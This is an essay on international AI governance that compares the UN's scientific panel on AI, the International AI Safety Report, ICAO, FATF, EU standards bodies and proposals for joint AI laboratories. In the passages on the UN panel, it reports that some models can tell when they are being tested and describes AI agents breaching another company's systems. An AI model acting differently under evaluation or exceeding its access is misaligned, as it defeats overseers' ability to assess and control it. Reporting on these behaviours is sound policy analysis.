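The first international assessment of AI began at a summit. *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* traces it to a decision by 30 countries, with representatives of the EU and the UN, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. They asked Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair a report inspired by the IPCC. It covers the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and the British government provides the secretariat.

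About a hundred experts contribute to each full edition. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but they don't approve the summary. The British science department (DSIT) gave the chair "ultimate responsibility" for the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). This arrangement makes the report much faster to produce than the IPCC's. The interim edition came out in May 2024, six months after the Bletchley summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, ahead of a summit in Paris, and the second in February 2026, with two short updates in between.

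But this arrangement depends heavily on one person and one host country. Governments that dislike a finding can dismiss it as the opinion of Bengio's team, and Britain could stop paying for the secretariat. The report also concentrates on safety, so it is less useful to a government mainly worried about access to AI. The UN panel has a broader scope and a firmer legal basis.

### The UN panel and its first report

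The UN General Assembly adopted the panel's founding resolution, A/RES/79/325, without a vote in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. It must publish an annual report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and it can add shorter "thematic briefs" when it sees a need. Like the IPCC, it assesses existing research. Military AI is outside its mandate. The resolution doesn't give governments a right to approve, amend or delay the panel's findings.

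More than 2,600 people applied. According to the Inquirer, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates before Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a list of 40. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs.

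The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, days before the first Global Dialogue. Its members had three months to prepare it, and met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The text represents a "broad consensus", and members do not have to agree with every point.

The panel's central conclusion is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. Part of the problem is technical, since models now score almost perfectly on many older tests and some can tell when researchers are testing them. The panel also blames companies' control of information. Companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. The panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems.

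The panel's second group of conclusions is about who builds AI and who benefits. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. Private companies produced 91 percent of the notable models of 2025. The panel argues that access to these models isn't enough to make them useful. In India, for example, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but the screening saved patients' sight because clinics already existed to treat them afterward.

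The panel also openly acknowledged that it found little evidence about how well the instruments for governing AI work in practice, though it counted more than 40 types, from laws to company codes. That gap is serious for anyone choosing among institutions, and the panel plans a brief on the subject.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) objects that the panel defines AI systems as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who design them. Salvaggio thinks this attempt at neutrality is itself political, because other policymakers will copy the definition. The objection to the definition is fair, but the report says a lot about companies' choices elsewhere, and Salvaggio quotes a passage that blames harm mainly on decisions about design and deployment. De Pryck describes a similar complaint about IPCC summaries, which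 tend to avoid implicating particular actors. No government edited the AI report, so some of its vagueness probably comes from writing by consensus and trying not to prescribe policy.

The two panels compare as follows:

| Feature | IPCC | UN panel on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members | Governments | 40 individual experts |
| Who writes | Hundreds of authors, recruited for each report | The members, with help from UN staff |
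| Who selects the writers | The elected Bureau, largely from nominations by governments and observer organizations | The Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly appoints |
| Who sets the outline | Governments | The panel, within its mandate |
| Review before publication | Two rounds, the second including governments | No required rounds; the panel may consult outside experts |
| Government approval | Line by line for the summary | None |
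| Pace | Six to seven years per cycle | One report a year, plus briefs |
| Rules of procedure | Governments decide them in plenary | The resolution doesn't say who decides them |
| Main forum for its findings | Negotiations under the UN climate treaty | The Global Dialogue, which can't make binding rules |

The UN panel has more freedom than the IPCC at almost every stage, but governments have made fewer commitments to it. They can praise its report in Geneva and ignore it at home without contradicting anything they signed. They may also be able to end the panel's mandate, since the General Assembly may decide whether to continue it at the session that begins in September 2027.

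### Independence from whom?

Countries disagreed about how much distance the panel should have from governments. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel, through which they could give guidance on its administration and governance. They also wanted a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke was not a neutral observer, but the final resolution fits his account.

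Both sides had reasonable arguments. Line-by-line approval has allowed governments to weaken climate findings, and a government that hosts large AI companies would have plenty of reasons to weaken findings about AI. But most developing countries have few AI researchers and no leading AI company, so a formal link to the panel would have been one of their few ways to influence which questions it studies. De Pryck notes that a small group of countries dominates IPCC approval sessions, although every member has a seat, so a formal link might have helped developing countries less than they hoped.

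Removing the formal link also leaves less visible kinds of influence in place. The resolution asked the UN to support the panel within its existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. The report shows no sign that any of them tried to influence the panel. But a panel that needs donations has to care what donors think, and poorer countries are less able to give. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assesses.

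Everyone in the negotiations agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet by Oweke's count, four of its 40 members have their main jobs at big US technology firms. They can't outvote the other 36, and they can't easily block a finding, because the panel needs only broad consensus. But they could have a lot of influence over a technical passage if few colleagues know the subject as well as they do. The resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest as candidates and throughout their terms, but it has no rule for when a member must withdraw from a discussion.

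The ozone panels benefited from industry experts, so excluding company employees altogether could be a mistake, but the case for including them is weaker for the UN's AI panel. Those experts brought practical knowledge that the ozone panels could check against what competitors were doing. AI companies keep secret much of what they know about their newest models, and an employee on the UN panel probably can't share it. The panel's preliminary report contains conclusions that companies won't like, such as the statement that assurance of safety largely depends on their goodwill. That is some evidence that the four members didn't soften the report, but the evidence would be stronger if the panel published outside reviewers' comments and its replies, as the IPCC does.

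Governments also wanted some distance from the UN itself, because UN agencies compete for money and mandates. Oweke says they didn't want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on many agencies. That office coordinates it anyway. The panel is partly safeguarded because the staff who help with drafting and editing answer to the panel on content and to a separate institution, the UN University, on administrative matters.

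None of these arrangements satisfied the United States. Its representative complained about "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members, and said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel can only publish assessments, so it would not take authority from any government. Still, its careful design did not win over the country with the most AI computing power. The United States voted against the panel even though two Americans sit on it and no government can edit its reports.

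### Can the evidence arrive in time?

The panel describes its readers' main problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. The idea comes from the International AI Safety Report, which the panel cites. Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the panel, so the two don't independently confirm each other.

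A yearly report is better than one every six or seven years. The panel cites a study in which the length of the software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold between yearly reports. Over six years, it would grow more than a thousandfold even at the slower rate, so an assessment on the IPCC's schedule would be useless as a guide to current systems.

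But a year is still a long gap between reports. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, rose from 8 percent to 45 percent in 16 months. If progress continues at a similar pace, the scores in one annual report will be well out of date before the next one appears. The next annual report will come in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the preliminary report's web page.

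Briefs can fill some of the time between reports. The panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026 and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief is about an incident that summer in which OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of the company Hugging Face.

However, publishing faster only shortens the delay between research and its readers. It doesn't help when nobody has done the research, or when a company has done it but hasn't published the results. On AI's effect on jobs, for example, the panel cites American data in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by roughly 15 percent, relative to other workers, in the occupations most exposed to AI. Danish data show almost no effect. Governments would learn of this disagreement sooner if reports were more frequent, but only further studies can explain it. The panel can't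 carry out those studies because its mandate is to assess existing research, and it has no right to demand companies' data.

The faster schedule also leaves less time for scrutiny. The IPCC's two rounds of review normally take at least sixteen weeks together, which is longer than the UN panel had to produce its preliminary report. The panel calls that report a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of the outside criticism will come after publication. Oweke notes that the panel's briefs face a lower level of scientific scrutiny than its annual reports, and the panel released the first brief as an "advance unedited version".

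Long reviews don't catch every error. The IPCC's 2007 assessment wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. The claim passed every round of review, and the IPCC acknowledged the mistake only in 2010. It later adopted a formal procedure for correcting errors. A panel that reports every year can fix its mistakes in the next edition, so lighter review is reasonable for a broad survey of AI. Lighter review is riskier for a brief about a named company or a recent event, because governments may act on the brief within days. For such briefs, even two weeks of review by outsiders with no ties to the company would probably be worth the delay.

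The ozone treaty dealt with late evidence differently. Governments signed it in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. They agreed to moderate cuts and a fixed schedule for reconsidering them, then used later findings to revise those limits. No international agreement on frontier AI sets limits that governments could tighten or relax in response to the UN panel's findings.

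## How does a body that writes rules and standards get them adopted?

Someone would have to draft limits on frontier AI before governments could tighten or relax them. In Stix's scheme, this is the job of a developer of rules. The developer then needs other people to adopt the draft, which they are usually not obliged to do.

Stix wants the developer to choose some of its own subjects and to have a mandate that outlasts elections, so that it can propose rules that governments need but haven't asked for. But the developer also needs governments to act on its drafts, and they are more likely to act on drafts they requested. Stix warns that several governments recently tried to appoint commissioners for future generations, and most of these attempts soon failed.

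### The commissioners for future generations

An earlier office of this kind shows what can go wrong. Israel's parliament, the Knesset, created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. Its head, the retired judge Shlomo Shoham, could demand information from ministries and give opinions on bills with long-term effects. He had no veto, but he could ask for time to prepare an opinion, and a badly timed delay can stop a bill from passing. When his term ended in 2006, the Knesset appointed no successor, and it later abolished the post. Members had complained about the cost and about an unelected official interfering in their work.

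Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, an environmental lawyer, as commissioner for future generations in 2008. He could investigate complaints about environmental damage and intervene in court cases. When a new constitution took effect in 2012, the government merged his office into the general human rights ombudsman's, where a deputy with weaker powers took over responsibility for future generations.

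Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. The commissioner can only make recommendations, but a public body that receives one must take all reasonable steps to follow it, unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to the same goal. It must also publish its response. The Israeli and Hungarian offices annoyed majorities that had the power to close them, while the Welsh law makes ignoring a recommendation slightly embarrassing and leaves the decision with elected politicians. A developer of AI rules could probably survive longer on the Welsh terms, though three offices are too few to prove this and politics in the three countries differ.

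### Aviation: a standard takes effect unless most states object

ICAO has much more influence over its members than any of these commissioners had. It turns a draft into practice in six steps:

1. Drafting. A panel of specialists writes a proposed standard, for example on flight recorders.
2. Review. The Air Navigation Commission, whose members serve as experts and not as national delegates, examines the draft and sends it to all 193 member states for comment.
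3. Adoption. ICAO's Council, which the member states elect, adopts the standard by a two-thirds vote. It then takes effect unless a majority of all the member states register their disapproval.
4. Differences. A state that can't or won't follow the standard has to notify ICAO, which tells the other states. In practice many states report late or incompletely.
5. Audit. ICAO checks whether each state has the laws, licensing system and inspectors to oversee its own airlines and airports.
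6. Consequences. Other states decide whether to let the country's aircraft in.

The first three steps depend heavily on the Chicago Convention of 1944. Governments ratified the treaty once, and the technical standards are in annexes that ICAO's Council can change without a new ratification. A new standard applies to any government that does nothing, so inaction, which usually hinders international bodies, helps ICAO get its standards adopted.

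ICAO cannot ground an aircraft. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, describe how states supply the missing force. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries meet ICAO standards, and can bar a country's airlines if it does not. China recognizes foreign flight crew licenses only if the country that issued them applies at least ICAO's minimum requirements. (Writers on AI sometimes refer to "ICAO certification", but ICAO issues no such certificate. A country gets a clean audit, and other governments decide what to make of it.)

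Thailand came under this pressure in 2015, when ICAO's auditors found serious weaknesses in how the country licensed its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai carriers from adding flights, and the US regulator downgraded Thailand that December. The Thai government set up a new aviation authority and recertified its airlines, and ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017. The threat works better when a country has the means to comply. After a critical audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff, according to Trager and colleagues.

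### Money laundering: a public list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has no treaty. It publishes 40 recommendations, such as requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Assessors, many of them officials from other governments, visit a country and grade it on whether its laws match the recommendations and whether those laws achieve 11 practical outcomes, such as convicting money launderers. A country with serious gaps gets time to fix them. If it doesn't fix enough, FATF puts it on a public "gray list" and monitors its progress on an agreed plan to fix the remaining gaps. A much shorter blacklist has included North Korea and Iran for years, and FATF asks all governments to take special measures against the countries on it.

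Gray-listing carries no official penalty, and the pressure comes mostly from banks. A bank in Frankfurt will ask more questions about a payment to a listed country, charge more to process it, or stop serving customers there. The most careful estimate of the effect comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund. They studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. To separate the effect of listing from that of a country's other problems, they used a machine-learning method that picks control variables from a long list of candidates. They estimated that gray-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP, and foreign direct investment alone by 3 percent of GDP.

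Those effects are very large and may be overestimated, because the method can only adjust for things that someone has measured. A corruption scandal, for example, could both frighten investors and lead to a listing. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found a smaller effect on a different measure in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016). In records from SWIFT, the network that banks use for international payments, gray-listed countries received up to 10 percent fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent didn't change.

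Both studies measure how much listing hurts, but a painful penalty might not change any laws. A 2019 study by Julia Morse addresses adoption more directly, and found that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than other countries did. For example, FATF moved Thailand to a more serious category in 2012, the Thai parliament passed new laws early in 2013, and FATF took the country off its lists that June. It is much harder to establish whether criminals launder less money as a result. A government that mainly wants to get off a list may pass the law and rarely use it, so FATF grades outcomes as well as laws.

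### Technical standards and the EU's long wait

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its sister body for electrical technology, the IEC, are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, and neither body has anything like ICAO's audits or FATF's lists. Their members are national standards institutes, and experts from companies do much of the drafting. In December 2023 they published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard on how an organization should manage its AI. A company can follow it and hire an auditor to certify that it does.

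The EU has a formal procedure for giving standards legal effect. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organizations, to write standards that support a law. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence*, their joint AI committee adopts ISO/IEC texts where they fit and writes its own where EU law requires something else. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that officials then check whether a finished standard accurately reflects the AI Act. If it does, the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, and regulators then presume that a company following the standard meets the corresponding legal requirement. A company can still comply another way, but it then has to demonstrate compliance itself.

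This procedure has been slow for AI. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested standards in May 2023 for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. CEN and CENELEC missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and a second in August 2025.

That October their technical boards adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group that would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the key standards ready by the end of 2026. The boards also cut the number of stages before publication. CMS, a law firm, reported that several members of the technical committee thought this could undermine consensus.

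The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It describes the quality management system that a provider of high-risk AI needs, including how the company documents its systems and controls them from design to retirement. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says the standard "changes everything", which overstates the importance of one standard out of a long list. EN 18286 gained legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The other standards were still in development that month.

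The committee could not simply have copied the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, so the EU needed a new one. BSI (2026), the British standards institute, compared the international standard with the AI Act's article on quality management and found that it doesn't match the legal duties as written. For example, the Act requires a strategy for complying with the law itself, which the ISO/IEC text leaves out.

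The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act, cites the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the rules for uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Microsoft describes industry standards as a first layer on which domestic regulation builds. The EU passed its law before the standards were ready, so companies faced legal duties before they had an agreed way to meet them.

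This is the opposite of the problem that worried Stix. CEN and CENELEC had so much standing that the law was delayed for them, although their committee members are unelected. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness about how these organizations work (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That seems reasonable, since delays at these private bodies can help postpone a law by more than a year.

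The four systems differ most in who checks compliance and in what a refusal costs:

| Body | How a text gains force | Who checks | Cost of refusing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICAO | Council vote, unless most member states disapprove | ICAO audits states; some states also run their own checks | Other countries may restrict the state's airlines |
| FATF | Governments put the recommendations into national law | Assessors, many from other governments | Public listing, and more cautious banks |
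| ISO/IEC | A contract or a law refers to the standard | Auditors whom companies hire | None, unless a customer or regulator requires it |
| CEN and CENELEC | The Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal | Companies, outside assessors and regulators, depending on the product | The company must prove compliance another way |

According to the European Parliament's briefing, none of the European standards the Commission had requested as of October 2026 was for general-purpose models, the category that includes frontier AI.

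### Two designs for frontier AI

The Advanced AI Governance Organization that Ho and colleagues propose would fill this gap internationally, so each regulator wouldn't have to work out the right precautions alone. It could also monitor compliance. In the mildest version, governments would report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. A stricter version would review national regulators, as FATF and ICAO do, and the strictest would inspect data centers, somewhat like nuclear inspections. To attract members, the organization could make access to advanced AI or computing power conditional on joining.

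Ho and colleagues say they don't know which procedures would be both legitimate and effective. They also see a problem of scope that ICAO never had. Airliners are easy to tell from other vehicles, but a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be outdated and widely available, so the organization would have to keep redrawing the line between systems that need international rules and systems that anyone may use.

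Trager and colleagues, a group that overlaps with the first, proposed a more specific plan in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies. To earn a certificate, a country would need laws that meet the international standard and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version, the regulator would license AI companies, large data centers and the training of large models. Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell them advanced chips.

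Certifying countries rather than companies avoids sending foreign inspectors into leading AI companies, where they might learn how to build the models and tell their governments. Each government inspects its own companies, and the organization assesses the government. A small country without experts could ask the organization to inspect companies on its behalf. However, a government may be lenient with a national champion. Trager and colleagues would therefore have the organization assess results as well as laws, as FATF does, but it would be difficult to judge a regulator's results without seeing inside the companies it regulates.

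### A worked example with three countries

Suppose Norland has the leading AI companies and makes most advanced chips. Midland is a large market with few AI companies. Isla is a small country that has attracted one AI company by having no safety rules. The company earns $10 billion a year, of which $5 billion comes from Norland, $4 billion from Midland and $1 billion from Isla. Meeting the international standard would cost it $2 billion a year.

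With no certification scheme, Isla's company keeps $10 billion under lax rules and would keep $8 billion under strict ones, so Isla has no economic reason to change. If Norland and Midland get certified and close their markets to AI from uncertified countries, the company would keep only the $1 billion from home unless Isla adopts the standard, which would let it keep $8 billion. Isla will probably join. It would still gain by joining if only Midland closed its market, because the company would keep $6 billion if Isla stayed out and $8 billion if it joined.

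The trade restrictions would fail, however, if Isla were a big country whose company earned $9 billion at home and $1 billion abroad, because staying out would leave $9 billion and joining would leave $8 billion. The United States and China resemble this larger Isla, at least in having huge home markets. The scheme could therefore spread a standard to countries that depend on foreign customers, but the two leading AI powers would have to want it for other reasons. Trager and colleagues recognize that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation or nuclear power, where they shared an interest in safe flights and in keeping other states from getting the bomb.

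Enforcement is also difficult, because Norland may be friendly with the small Isla and prefer to leave its border open. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to impose the trade restrictions to be certified. Norland would then lose its certificate by sparing Isla, and Midland would have to shut out Norland's AI as well. Punishing a rule-breaker normally takes political effort, but this condition would make it the default, and countries would have to make an effort to avoid it. Midland might be unable to do without Norland's AI, however, and break the rule too. Trager and colleagues concede that a key country's departure could set off such a cascade. Norland's size would protect it, as size would protect the larger Isla.

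Borders are also harder to control for AI than for aviation. An aircraft arrives at an airport with a known country of registration. But a company in Midland can use Isla's model over the internet, or download a copy if Isla's company has published it, and then sell a product that shows no trace of it. Trager and colleagues expect that export controls would have to evolve to deal with software. Until they do, the threat to close markets is more credible for chips and for large companies with assets abroad than for models.

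### Can standards keep up with AI?

The most common objection to these bodies is that AI changes faster than they can write rules and standards. An ICAO standard takes about two years from its first formal review to when states must apply it. The EU's first AI standard took 41 months from the Commission's request to its legal effect. Even at the slower of the growth rates the UN panel cites, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would have grown almost sixtyfold in those 41 months.

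How much this matters depends on what the standard contains. EN 18286 is mostly about procedures, such as keeping records and assigning responsibility, which are useful whatever the model can do. Numerical thresholds become outdated much faster. In 2023 Trager and colleagues gave the example of requiring a license to train any model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. The next year Meta published Llama 3, whose 70-billion-parameter version took roughly six times that amount to train. The paper did say governments would need to adjust the number over time.

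One way to avoid years of ratification is to keep technical details out of the treaty or law and let a specialized body update them. ICAO's annexes and the adjustable limits in the ozone treaty work this way. This only helps if the specialized body is fast. The EU also put the requirements in a law and left the details to experts, but then had to wait for them to finish. A fixed date for each revision might help, especially if the old version stayed in force when the committee missed the date.

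A body can also start with a few countries. FATF's founders, the G7 and a handful of others, took less than a year to write the first 40 recommendations, and more than 200 jurisdictions have now committed to the current version. Ho and colleagues propose that a small group of frontier AI states, or of like-minded countries, could deal with urgent risks first, but warn that enlisting others later may be harder. FATF overcame this partly through its lists, which put pressure on countries that had no part in writing the recommendations. That would be harder with AI if the group started without China or the United States, because neither is as easy to pressure as a small economy that needs foreign banks.

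The quickest option is an interim rule that applies until a better one is ready. In February 2016 ICAO's Council banned cargo shipments of lithium-ion batteries on passenger aircraft, because a battery fire could overwhelm an aircraft's fire protection. The ban took effect less than six weeks later. ICAO intended it to last until experts had finished a standard for safer packaging, which it expected by 2018, but the ban stayed in force for years after that. ICAO could act quickly because the rule was simple, the danger was obvious and airlines did not want the risk. AI companies have more to lose from an interim rule that delays a release, so they would probably resist it harder.

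The EU chose a voluntary code of practice as its stopgap for general-purpose AI. The European Parliament's briefing points out that the code is legally weak, because only companies that follow a harmonized standard are presumed to comply with the law. Withholding that presumption from the code is a sensible way to limit the damage from a hurried text, since regulators can still question a company that follows it, but it also gives companies less reason to sign.

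## Should an international body build AI itself?

A code of practice or a standard has an effect only if AI companies follow it. An international body that built AI itself could apply its own precautions without persuading a company to adopt them.

People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the phrase for different plans. Some want a laboratory that studies how to make AI safe. Others want one that builds frontier models for scientists, governments and the public. A few want a single project that replaces its competitors, so that nobody else trains frontier models. Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, used the phrase even more loosely in 2025, when she called a plan to subsidize data centers "akin to a CERN for AI", although companies would use the centers to build their own models (quoted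 in PEX Network's *EU launches InvestAI & AI Champions initiatives, scraps AI Liability Directive*).

Proposals for an international body to build AI differ in which countries must join, how much secrecy they need and how much they cost. Safety research is most useful when everyone can read it, and a few countries can start it without the rest. A laboratory that builds frontier models has to pay for far more computing and guard the models' weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, because anyone who steals a copy of them has the model. A project meant to replace all others fails if even one capable country stays out.

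| Purpose | Members it needs | What it can publish | Money it needs | Closest precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety research | A few willing governments, and companies that lend their models | Most findings, but not the borrowed models | Much less than a frontier company spends, if companies lend models | CERN |
| Frontier models for public use | Governments that can pay; others can be users | Some research, but perhaps not the models | Enough to keep up with the leading companies, or to buy from them | ITER for building, Gavi for buying |
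| A single project that replaces its competitors | Every country that can train frontier models | Very little | The full cost of frontier AI, plus the cost of catching cheats | The Atomic Development Authority, proposed in 1946 |

### Two shared laboratories

Twelve European countries signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and CERN now has 25 members. Together they contribute roughly 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year, each in proportion to its national income. Each has one vote in the governing Council, so Germany, which pays about a fifth of the budget, has the same vote as Estonia. A simple majority is enough for most decisions, but the Council tries to get close to unanimity. The convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public.

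Governments accepted these terms because they had little to lose. After the war, no European country could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone, and many of Europe's physicists were leaving for the United States. Nobody expected the research to produce a product or a weapon, so governments gave away nothing valuable by publishing it. A frontier model is both a product and a possible weapon, so CERN is a poor guide to building one. It is a better guide to safety research, where members gain if their rivals use the results.

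ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France, shows how a joint project can run late and over budget even when everyone wants it to succeed. Its seven members are the EU, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. In 2006 they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first experiments to begin in 2016. The cost has since passed €20 billion, and in 2024 ITER's managers moved the start of research to 2034. They don't expect to use the fuel mixture a power plant would use until 2039.

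Part of the trouble is that members contribute mostly parts instead of cash, because each government wants its own industry to learn how to make them. Factories on three continents therefore have to produce huge components that fit together exactly, and in 2022 engineers found defects that took years to repair. An AI laboratory could avoid much of this by collecting cash and buying standard chips. But delays would do it more harm, because a model finished two years late would no longer be at the frontier, while a fusion reactor is still worth having if it opens late.

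### An owner for dangerous technology

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its government knew this wouldn't last. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked a group of consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member.

The consultants thought inspection alone would fail. Making fuel for power stations involves many of the same steps as making explosives for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government intended. They also doubted that talented scientists would spend their careers policing other people's work.

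The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would control the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material, and do its own research. Countries could keep safer activities, such as medical research with radioactive materials. Cheating would be much easier to recognize, because any private or national enrichment plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a warning and plants of their own.

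Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan to the UN, made it tougher. He wanted guaranteed punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs only in stages, as the system of control came into operation. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned and destroyed first. It also objected to foreigners running plants on its soil, under an authority in which the United States could usually count on a majority. In December 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not work without Soviet consent, which never came. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and the IAEA, founded in 1957, was set up to inspect nuclear material instead of owning it.

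Mistrust between the two governments might have made any plan fail. But the dispute over who moves first would come up again with AI. The country in the lead would have to give up its advantage before it could be sure others had stopped, and the others would have to stop while the leader was still ahead.

### Buying instead of building

Gavi, a partnership founded in 2000, gets vaccines to children in poor countries but doesn't develop them itself. Donor governments and the Gates Foundation provide most of the money, and they share the board with recipient governments, UN agencies and vaccine manufacturers.

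Gavi's best-known funding mechanism addresses companies' unwillingness to build factories for customers who can't pay. In 2009 donors set aside $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia. A manufacturer that promised to supply vaccines for ten years at $3.50 or less per dose got a share of this fund, which raised the amount it received for early doses to $7 each. The donors guaranteed a market in this way, but the companies still took on the technical risk.

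An international body that bought AI for its members would be as vulnerable to losing its supply as COVAX was during the COVID-19 pandemic. Gavi helped run COVAX, a scheme to buy vaccines for every country, but rich governments had signed contracts for most of the early doses. In March 2021, India held back exports from COVAX's largest supplier. An AI company's home government could block a sale in the same way.

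### The designs for AI

Ho and colleagues based their proposed AI Safety Project on CERN and ITER. It would have its own engineers and computing power, and would borrow AI models under agreements with leading companies. Its reputation and equipment might attract researchers who would otherwise not work on safety. Ho and colleagues expected a few governments worried about AI risk to start the project with companies and civil society groups. More countries would join later, so that people around the world would trust and use the results. The project would publish its safety findings, but it could license commercially valuable inventions cheaply to its members, which would give governments a reason to join.

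Ho and colleagues justify their Frontier AI Collaborative, which could buy AI or build it, by pointing to gaps in the market. Commercial models may work badly in some languages or cost too much. Companies also protect their secrets by restricting how outsiders can use a model, which rules out some valuable uses. But like the UN panel, Ho and colleagues doubt that access alone would help much, and they aren't sure the collaborative would help poor countries more than other development spending would. This doubt applies more strongly to building models than to buying them, since money spent on chips can't pay for clinics or teachers.

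Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis go much further in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from developing it. It would be highly secure, put safety first and share the benefits among its members. Companies could still build AI systems for particular tasks. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis don't address whether such a ban is politically feasible or how governments would enforce it, the issues over which the Baruch Plan failed.

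MAGIC has the same main advantage as the Atomic Development Authority, because any large training run elsewhere would be a violation whatever its purpose. But a violation would be harder to detect. An enrichment plant has few uses, whereas a data center can be used to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so someone would still have to find out what its chips were doing.

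*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a more gradual route. The United States, its allies and AI companies would begin with a pilot project, invest more if it went well, and then merge the remaining frontier projects into it. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Access to advanced chips would give governments and companies a strong reason to take part. Belfield argues that a joint project could be safer and more legitimate than one run by a large technology company or a single state. Belfield adds that the case depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of computing, since a shared project makes less sense if many groups can build the same thing cheaply.

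### What Europe has started

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's announcement, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), says the initiative will combine public computing capacity with private investment to create a research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes the laboratory as a non-profit with €800 million in private commitments over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and says work is expected to begin in the second quarter of 2027.

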